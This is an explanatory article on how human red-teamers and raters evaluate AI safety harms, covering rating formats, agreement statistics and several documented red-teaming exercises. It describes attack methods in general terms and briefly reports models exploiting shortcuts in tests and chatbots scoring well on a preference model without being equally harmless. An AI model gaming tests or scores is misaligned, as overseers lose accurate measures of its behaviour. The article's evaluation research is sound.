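# Human raters and red-teamers in evaluating AI safety harms

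## What do human raters and red-teamers do?

Companies that build chatbots and other generative AI systems (software that produces text, images or actions in response to a request) use people to look for harmful outputs, such as hate speech, dangerous medical advice or help with a cyberattack. Red-teamers try to make the system produce something harmful. Raters read an output or a conversation and judge how harmful it is. Sometimes one person does both jobs.

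The term "red team" comes from the military, where one group plays the enemy to test a plan. Computer security later adopted the term (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025, *Organization Matters*). Red-teamers attack generative AI mostly by typing a request, reading the reply and trying again.

Programs now do much of this work too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which only 38 were manual. These figures count publications, not hours worked. Language models have also taken over part of the rating, but people still have to first decide what counts as harm.

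### From an attempt to a reported figure

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Someone first writes instructions for the red-teamers, covering which harm to look for, what is off limits and how long they have. Feffer and colleagues found that, in practice, time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and briefs ranged from naming a single risk to asking for any bad behaviour. Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers had one of the more open briefs.

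A red-teamer poses as a worried parent and asks a chatbot about a child's medicine. The chatbot answers carefully at first, but after the red-teamer rephrases the question, it recommends a dose that would injure the child. The red-teamer saves the conversation as an item, the term for a single output or conversation given to a rater.

In some exercises the red-teamer decides whether the attempt worked, while in others different people do the judging and reporting. Separating the jobs is useful because a red-teamer who earns a bonus for each success is not a neutral judge of success. In the invented case, two raters assess the conversation using a written guide. One marks it harmful, but the other marks it safe because the chatbot also said to consult a doctor. A third reviewer, a pharmacist, resolves the disagreement, a step called adjudication, and rules that giving the dose was still harmful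 despite the warning. If the team made 200 attempts and 30 are finally judged successful, the developer reports an attack success rate of 15%.

That number depends on every step before it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "success" that are often conflated. The developer's criterion, *s*, is whether a response really violates the policy, while *J* is the verdict that a human or automated judge gave. The reported rate is an average of *J*, although the developer wants to know about *s*.

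The items that human raters review have grown longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the older routine as a prompt, an answer and an evaluator's judgement on the answer. Current systems also work as agents, using tools over many steps, so a reviewer may have to read a long record of actions. This review can change the result substantially. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The test measured ability rather than harm, but safety results go through the same kind of review.

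### Who does the work

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks through online platforms. Contractors work on longer projects, often through a staffing company. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such project at OpenAI, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of replies. Their instructions are to escalate anything with a potential safety concern. Most of this work is quality control, such as judging whether a reply is clear or too flattering. OpenAI runs its safety reviews of user chats separately, but the rater's routine is much the same. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

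OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). Some of them work for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and check training data. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Projects of this size need a second layer of reviewers to check the first, partly to catch contractors who use a chatbot to do the job. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about paying no attention and choosing answers at random, or picking the worst one on purpose. One anonymous account doesn't show how common this is, but it does explain why careful projects plant checks among their items.

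Some judgements need training that crowdworkers lack. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Members of the public also take part, in organised events or for prize money. A red-teamer at a Chinese outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that his company looks for especially aggressive "high-quality users" and places them among its professionals.

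Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, at technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had under a year of experience. One described starting the day by reading about new threats, then planning tests, simulating attacks, analysing the results and writing a report with suggested fixes. In computer security, a separate "blue team" would make the fixes, but at several of these organisations the same people both attacked the systems and fixed them. The researchers found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, so the study is better evidence of what the job involves than of how common each arrangement is.

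Independent evaluators work for outside organisations and test a developer's systems with its agreement. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and who are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they test. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Their remit goes beyond judging single outputs and includes safeguards and monitoring. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

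Evaluators' access is contested, and their independence is less useful when the developer chooses what they can examine. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the OpenAI assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

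### Four forms of judgement

The simplest question for a rater is whether an output breaks the policy, yes or no. These answers are quick to give and easy to turn into a rate, but a mildly rude joke and a workable plan for violence get the same label if the policy forbids both.

An ordered scale, say from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), keeps that difference. But one rater's 3 may be another's 4 unless the guide describes each step with examples. An average score can also mislead, because going from 4 to 5 may matter far more than going from 1 to 2.

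Raters can also compare two outputs and mark the worse one. Many people find this easier than scoring, and it helps developers find out whether a new version improved on the old one. It cannot show that either version is safe, since the better of two outputs may still be dangerous.

Category tags record the kind of harm, such as hate speech, self-harm or dangerous advice. An item can have several tags. Developers use them to decide which team should fix a problem and to see which kinds of harm nobody has tested. Projects often combine rating formats. For instance, raters may first give each item a yes/no flag, then add a tag and a severity score to the items they flagged.

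### Finding a harm and measuring how often it occurs

A red-teamer needs only one bad case to prove that a system can fail, and that case need not come from a random sample. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". In an example from OpenAI's playbook, expert red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied.

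Estimating how often a harm occurs requires a sample drawn by a known rule from a defined group of users, period and version of the system. Red-teamers instead look where they expect to find problems, so a 15% attack success rate does not mean that the harm occurs in 15% of ordinary conversations.

Random sampling finds few examples of rare harms. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have the kind of mental-health-related conversations it was studying, so a random sample of a thousand users would include about one. OpenAI therefore also tests with prompts chosen for high risk, which produce many difficult items for clinicians to read. The resulting failure rate applies only to those items.

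A random sample with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound on the true rate of harm, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs contain no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So finding no harm in 1,000 outputs is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

An attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a prompt was harmful, whereas the second got one response. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. Likewise, a red-teamer with forty tries will have a higher success rate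 than an equally skilled colleague with one.

Coverage is how much of the range of possible harms, users and outputs an evaluation has examined. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees works on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member monitors an assigned list of keywords. The team discusses only what is on the lists. Such a team could monitor every keyword perfectly and still miss any harm left off the lists.

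### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it with other raters or on another day gives the same result, and valid if it measures the harm it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a policy that defines a bad output as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings would have nothing to do with safety.

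The same researchers looked at ten test prompts that an earlier study had classified as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly fine. A high "success" rate on these prompts therefore shows mainly that the chatbot answers acceptable questions.

Raters' mistakes distort the figure even when the prompts are good. Let α be the true share of harmful outputs, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Then the expected reported rate is

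TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 1% of outputs are harmful, and raters catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the rest, the reported rate is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge who is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors lean in different directions for the two systems, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Rating more items would reduce random variation, which is a problem of reliability, but would not reduce this bias.

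### Measuring agreement

Developers rarely know the true answer for each item, so they check whether raters agree with one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgement. If two raters read the same 100 outputs and each flag 10 as harmful, with 5 flagged by both, they agree on 90 outputs (the 5 both flagged and the 85 neither did), so percent agreement is 90%.

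| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 outputs, or 90%. But two people who flagged 10% of outputs at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag an output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining room that the raters achieved:

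κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale from 1977 labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Percent agreement is misleading when harms are rare because most items are harmless and easy to agree on. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs. If rater A flags 10 and rater B flags none, they agree on 90%, but kappa is 0. If each flags 50 and they share 45, they also agree on 90%, but kappa is 0.80. If each flags one output, but not the same one, they agree on 98% without agreeing on any harm. Kappa is also very sensitive to single items when flags are this rare. If both raters had flagged the same output, kappa would have risen from about 0 to 1. With rare harms it makes sense to report the raw counts too, and to add more items that are likely to be harmful.

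Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every item as long as each item gets the same number of raters. It replaces percent agreement with the share of rater pairs that agree. Suppose three raters read 100 outputs. All three flag 5 of them, only one rater flags each of 9 others, and nobody flags the remaining 86. On each of the 9 split items, one pair in three agrees, so average agreement is (91 + 9 × 1/3)/100 = 94%. The raters gave 24 flags in 300 judgements, or 8%, so chance agreement is 0.08² + 0.92² ≈ 85% and kappa is about 0.59.

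Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, which matters when contractors come and go, and it can weight disagreements by size. On a five-point scale with squared distances, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. For the two raters in the table, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, because all disagreements on a yes/no judgement are the same size.

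The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time, according to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper. Whether that is good depends on how often they faulted the replies. If two raters agree 74% of the time and each faults half the replies, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. If each faults 15%, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement is no better than chance.

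## How is a crowd red-teaming exercise run, and what does it find?

Organisations that publish red-teaming results often say little about how they got them. Feffer and colleagues found that some release their full instructions, while others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, which ran from November 2021 to June 2022, is unusually well documented. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the instructions, pay rates and statistical methods, and listed many things that went wrong. They also released data on 38,961 attacks, each a conversation in which a worker tried to provoke harm.

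The researchers' trouble with measurement is much more relevant today than their findings about which chatbot was safest, because those chatbots are long obsolete.

### The task

The red team consisted of 324 people in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and the other 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic told participants to "make the AI behave badly", suggested a few topics and asked them to be creative rather than try to make it swear.

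The instructions did not define harm. Ganguli and colleagues considered harm complex and subjective, so they let the workers decide what counted. In a companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave another reason: they wanted to test a training method, not settle what "harmless" means.

A worker began by writing a short description of the planned attack, then sent the chatbot a message. The chatbot returned two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation, usually for no more than four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each task consisted of five conversations, each typically on a different topic, and workers could complete more than one task.

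The chatbots' replies varied from one attempt to the next, so showing two at a time gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Each choice also gave Anthropic a pair of replies, with the more harmful one marked, that it could use for training.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task. The researchers thought workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, which would earn them at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the crowdworkers, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

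### Twelve chatbots and an automated score

Anthropic assigned workers at random to one of twelve chatbots and did not tell them which one they had. The chatbots came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four types:

- For the *plain* type, Anthropic gave an ordinary language model one sample conversation to imitate, so that it would respond like a chatbot.
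- For the *prompted* type, it gave the model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The *rejection sampling* type drafted 16 replies and showed the worker only the two with the best harmlessness scores.
- For the *RLHF* type (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Anthropic trained the chatbot itself to produce replies with better scores.

The scores came from a preference model, a separate language model that Anthropic trained on the workers' choices to predict which of two replies people would find less harmful. It assigns each reply a number, *s*. In the usual form of such a model, the gap between two numbers gives the predicted choice:

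P(people find A less harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same result as scores of −4 and −5. No score marks the point at which a reply becomes safe.

The workers' choices have the same limitation. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited harmlessness data that Anthropic had collected in this way. They read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as less harmful and judged 43.7% of them still harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed to answer properly, for instance by producing nonsense. In the remaining 11.8%, the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

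The auditors accepted each worker's own idea of a harmful request, so the 43.7% may include direct answers to mild questions. Some workers asked about violent crime and others about alphabet soup, and the data contain no severity labels.

Ganguli and colleagues also used the preference model to measure the results. They scored every chatbot reply in a conversation and kept the lowest score, so a conversation with replies scored 2, 1 and −3 counted as −3. Taking the average instead made little difference to their findings.

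### Which chatbots were harder to provoke

| Type | Attacks | Workers' own ratings | Preference-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | No clear trend with size | No clear trend with size |
| Prompted | 21,957 | About the same as plain | About the same as plain |
| Rejection sampling | 3,981 | Hardest to provoke, no clear trend with size | Hard to provoke at every size |
| RLHF | 7,871 | No clear trend with size | Harder to provoke as size grew |

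Prompting the model with sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant gave little or no protection on either measure. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests had suggested that prompting worked. They suspected that the fixed list of prompts used in those tests was less adversarial than a person who adapts to each reply.

Chatbots using rejection sampling also did better on both measures. But they tended to stay harmless by being evasive, which doesn't help someone who needs an answer. Bai and colleagues found a similar tension in preference models, where one trained mainly to recognise harmlessness did much worse than chance at recognising helpfulness.

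By the preference model's scores, larger RLHF chatbots were harder to provoke, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling. The workers' own ratings, however, did not show this trend with size.

One likely reason is that Anthropic had trained the RLHF chatbots to do well on the same kind of score it later used to measure them. A chatbot can learn to get high scores from a preference model without becoming equally harmless to a human reader. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained chatbots against the first model and checked them with the second. The two models' scores were close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher.

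So part of the improvement could be an artefact, though it is less clear that this explains the trend with size. Larger preference models held up better in the same experiment, and Anthropic had paired each chatbot with a preference model of the same size, so the inflation should, if anything, have been smaller for the largest chatbots.

The self-ratings are also hard to compare. A worker who wanted a rude joke and one who wanted help with a robbery could both give a 4, and someone who has met a string of refusals may rate a small lapse highly. Ganguli and colleagues found that conversations with the same rating had widely varying scores, and that much noise could easily hide a modest trend.

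The main patterns held in a regression that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment platform. This makes it less likely that the patterns came from which workers happened to attack which chatbot, but the score is still not independent of the training. RLHF probably made the larger chatbots safer, though these data can't show how much safer a human judge would find them. The RLHF and rejection sampling chatbots still produced many harmful replies.

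### What the 35% success rate means

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Their ratings clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0, so they mostly saw an attack as a clear failure or a clear success.

Any attack success rate depends on the number of tries, and a worker who gets two replies in each of four turns has eight. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 34% of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply, compared with about 19% if the worker got one reply per turn. Real replies are not independent, because the worker continues from the more harmful of the two replies each turn, which probably raises the rate further.

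The overall success rate also depends on how the attacks are divided among the chatbots. The largest prompted chatbot received 17,739 attacks, 46% of the total, because Anthropic needed those conversations to train its preference models. If workers had succeeded 40% of the time against that chatbot and 30% of the time against each of the others, the overall rate would have been about 35%. If the attacks had been split equally among all twelve chatbots, it would have been about 31%, even with the same success rate against each one.

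### Did other people agree with the red-teamers?

Those success ratings all came from the people who carried out the attacks. To see whether others would agree, Ganguli and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted chatbot and half with the largest RLHF chatbot. Three reviewers rated each attack's success on the same 0 to 4 scale. Anthropic used only Upwork workers as reviewers, partly because it could keep in closer touch with them about distressing material.

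| Who rated | Form of rating | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Yes/no (3 or 4 counts as success) | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes/no | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues described this as poor to fair agreement. On the more lenient 1977 scale, the two yes/no figures would count as moderate. If raters judged 35% of conversations successful, two of them would agree by chance 54.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed on about 77% of conversations.

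Agreement rose with yes/no ratings partly because of how Fleiss's kappa works. In its standard form it ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 0 against a 4. Suppose four raters give a conversation 3, 3, 4 and 4. Only two of the six pairs match on the full scale, but all six match once 3 and 4 both count as success. With ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, still only two pairs match, because a 3 counts as success and a 2 does not. Small differences in rated severity may therefore explain part of the low agreement on the full scale, but the yes/no figures show that raters also often disagreed about whether the attack had worked at all.

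Leaving out the red-teamer's ratings raised agreement modestly on both kinds of rating, though this doesn't mean the reviewers were right. They may have agreed more with one another because they all judged from the transcript, while the red-teamer also knew what the attack was meant to achieve and how much effort it took.

The review covered under 3% of the attacks and two of the twelve chatbots. For the rest, the only person who judged whether an attack succeeded was the red-teamer who made it.

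### What the crowd found and missed

The reviewers also tagged each conversation with up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying. Among these five, attacks aimed at non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Tags for self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common, but the counts reflect only what the workers chose to try, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk.

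"Other" was also a common tag. The researchers had built their list from published taxonomies, industry moderation rules and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, but it still didn't cover much of what people tried. They concluded that a fixed list is unlikely to be complete and suggested that future exercises combine a list of harms with open exploration.

To look beyond the tagged sample, the researchers mapped all the attacks, placing similar conversations close together. They found some small groups they hadn't expected, including subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language.

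Another group contained 916 attempts to extract personal information. Some of the addresses the chatbots supplied did not exist. Inventing an address is a different failure from leaking a real one, but a rater who sees only the transcript can't tell which has happened.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Some workers were also consistently better than others at drawing out replies with low scores. The results on model type and size held up when the researchers adjusted for these differences. However, the adjustment can't make up for attacks that a broader group might have thought of, so the attacks are much less varied than a reader would expect from their number.

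The crowd was also unrepresentative of the US population. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population, and none was under 25. Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, so the researchers could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they tried or how well those attacks worked.

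Some workers reused a template, asking the same question with only a word or two changed. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task, so they could earn more by finishing tasks faster. Templated conversations add to the total without adding much coverage, and they can distort the success rate, because fifty near-copies of one successful template may count as fifty successes.

Nobody attacked the chatbots' ability to write code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept these loose to encourage creativity and said they didn't know how to balance guidance with creative freedom. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a type of attack that worked on the RLHF chatbots. The crowd had missed it in thousands of attempts against those chatbots, and it does not appear in the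 released data.

Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs. A confident answer to such a request may be accurate or useless, and only someone who knows about weapons or chemistry can tell which. The researchers did not know whether their workers had this knowledge, so a rating of 4 on one of these conversations might mean only that the answer sounded convincing. They proposed bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attacks that only an expert could judge.

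### What later exercises changed

Many later exercises set narrower targets and left less of the judging to the red-teamer. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise with 457 enrolled participants and three preset scenarios. The 30 top scorers formed the pool of red-teamers for a later event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios with written success criteria. An automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had experts from nine countries define the biases to look for before its first challenge began. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the scoring rewarded breadth and variety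 as well as volume, so reusing templates earned fewer points, and annotators needed a written guide and training for borderline cases. In the next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), participants succeeded only if they extracted a hidden code from an app. A program can check for the code without a human rater, but this method suits data leaks far better than hate speech or bad advice.

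## How do instructions and the choice of people shape which harms are found?

Red-teamers with open instructions choose which harms to look for, so the results depend on what occurs to them and what looks easy. If the organisers specify the harms instead, red-teamers examine a few closely and ignore the rest. Anthropic's crowdworkers had open instructions and never attacked the chatbots' ability to write code. Telling them to focus on code would have fixed this, but it would also have ruled out the subtle attempts to obtain misinformation that surprised the researchers.

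An organiser's preference for one kind of brief over another may depend partly on their training. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. The practitioners' academic background influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting harms into categories.

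### Assigning combinations of harm and group

Google DeepMind's STAR exercise (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave red-teamers a narrow target but let them choose how to reach it. In January 2024, 313 people in the United States attacked an unnamed chatbot, judged the results, or did both. They produced 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers usually stopped at four.

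A program wrote the brief for each conversation by filling in up to five parameters:

- the rule to break, such as a ban on hate speech
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

The program picked the group at random from four racial labels, three gender labels and eight combinations of the two, such as Black women. Two rules, three levels of adversariality and 15 groups make 90 possible combinations. If red-teamers spread 900 conversations evenly across them, each combination would get only 10, but each group would get 60 and each level 300. The researchers can therefore use the same conversations to answer several questions, which is why they say the extra detail adds no cost. But red-teamers can keep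 only a limited number of instructions in mind, and conclusions about any single combination rest on few conversations.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough red-teamers and raters from those groups.

Assigning combinations of race and gender also revealed a pattern that single labels would have hidden. Suppose a chatbot produces stereotypes in 30% of conversations about women of group A and men of group B, but in 10% of those about men of group A and women of group B. Each group and each gender then averages 20%, so the difference appears only in the combinations. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately. But a statistical model fitted the hate speech results better when it included race-gender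 combinations (p = 0.004, so chance alone would produce such an improvement about four times in a thousand). The same was true for stereotypes (p = 0.016). The chatbot seemed more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

### Comparing the topics that exercises reached

The researchers grouped up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources into 20 topics to see which topics the attacks covered. They compared STAR with Anthropic's exercise, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

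| Topic | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | under 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

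STAR's three most common topics made up 56% of its sample, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON, so its conversations were no more varied than the others. Unlike in the other exercises, STAR's organisers had chosen the topics on which the attacks concentrated. The exercises also used different people and chatbots, so the brief is not the only possible reason for the gaps.

All three exercises largely missed what real users complained about. Some of those complaints may have been about unhelpful answers rather than harm, and STAR's red-teamers could not upload files. Still, people trying to break a chatbot rarely asked it for ordinary advice, the most common topic in the flagged conversations.

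### Matching raters and settling disagreements

STAR's organisers also controlled who judged the conversations. They sent most of those that targeted a demographic group to raters from that group, and sent medical ones to medical professionals and public-affairs ones to fact-checkers. Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely did not", and explained their reasons.

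Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's text gives a much wider gap for the two rules combined, 45% against 30%, but its tables list 38% or 39% instead of 30%.) Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other raters more often accepted a disclaimer as a reason to pass the reply.

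Matching made less difference to the attacks. Members of the targeted group carried out half of them, and outsiders carried out the rest. Members broke the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%. Members broke at least one rule in 41% of attempts and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Members may still have thought of different attacks, which success rates don't measure.

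When two raters' scores were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. STAR calls this form of adjudication "arbitration", and the organisers kept all three ratings. The explanations showed which words in the rules caused disagreement. For instance, some raters thought that a fictional story containing a stereotype "promoted" it, while others thought the story only described it. A developer can fix that kind of disagreement by rewriting the rule.

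The paper does not compare results with and without arbitration, so it is unclear whether arbitration made the final verdicts more accurate. Agreement among raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on a yes/no version. The two-step threshold for arbitration also missed important disagreements. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably did not" are only one step apart, so those cases never reached an arbitrator, even though the raters disagreed about whether there was a violation.

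### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the instructions. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways that instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they include worked examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine concern the arrangements around the text: participants' expertise, the system they attack and how they access it, what is off limits, whether they attack, judge, or do both, how success is scored, the format of their reports, limits on time or attempts, whether they work at the same time, and what they gain by taking part.

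The researchers then took five real sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's 2022 brief. They used a language model to adapt each one to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most precise added a particular way of causing it.

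A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, followed each set to write 100 attack prompts, which an automated procedure then refined. The researchers aimed the attacks at five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave a valid attack-response pair. Gemini 3.8 Flash served as an LLM judge (a language model that rates outputs in place of a person). It scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

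| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / in some detail / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The partial recovery for precisely named risks came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate was 20.7% with the broadest wording, 16.0% with the intermediate wording and 22.7% with the most precise. From the broadest wording to the most precise, the rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. The researchers think that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, the rate for physical harm dropped from 13.9% to 5.3%. The overall figures therefore do not support a general rule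 that briefs should be very broad or very precise.

They also used a regression to compare how much the choice of harm and the choice of target model affected the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The standard deviation of the log odds was 0.273 between target models and 0.214 between kinds of harm. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.31 (e^0.273) for target models and 1.24 (e^0.214) for harms, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%. The harm named in the brief mattered nearly as much as the model under test, although these estimates are rough because they come from five models and three harms.

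The biggest limitation is that the attackers were language models. The researchers suggest that a definition of harm lowers success because it may trigger a safety refusal, which would not happen with a human red-teamer. The main patterns held when a more advanced model was the attacker or the target, but the experiment does not show how people would respond to the same wording.

The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original briefs, and the researchers measured length after the rewriting. The averages imply that two of the five briefs had examples and two had definitions, so each comparison is between two texts and three others that differ in many ways. Running thousands more attacks would not separate the effect of examples or definitions from those other differences.

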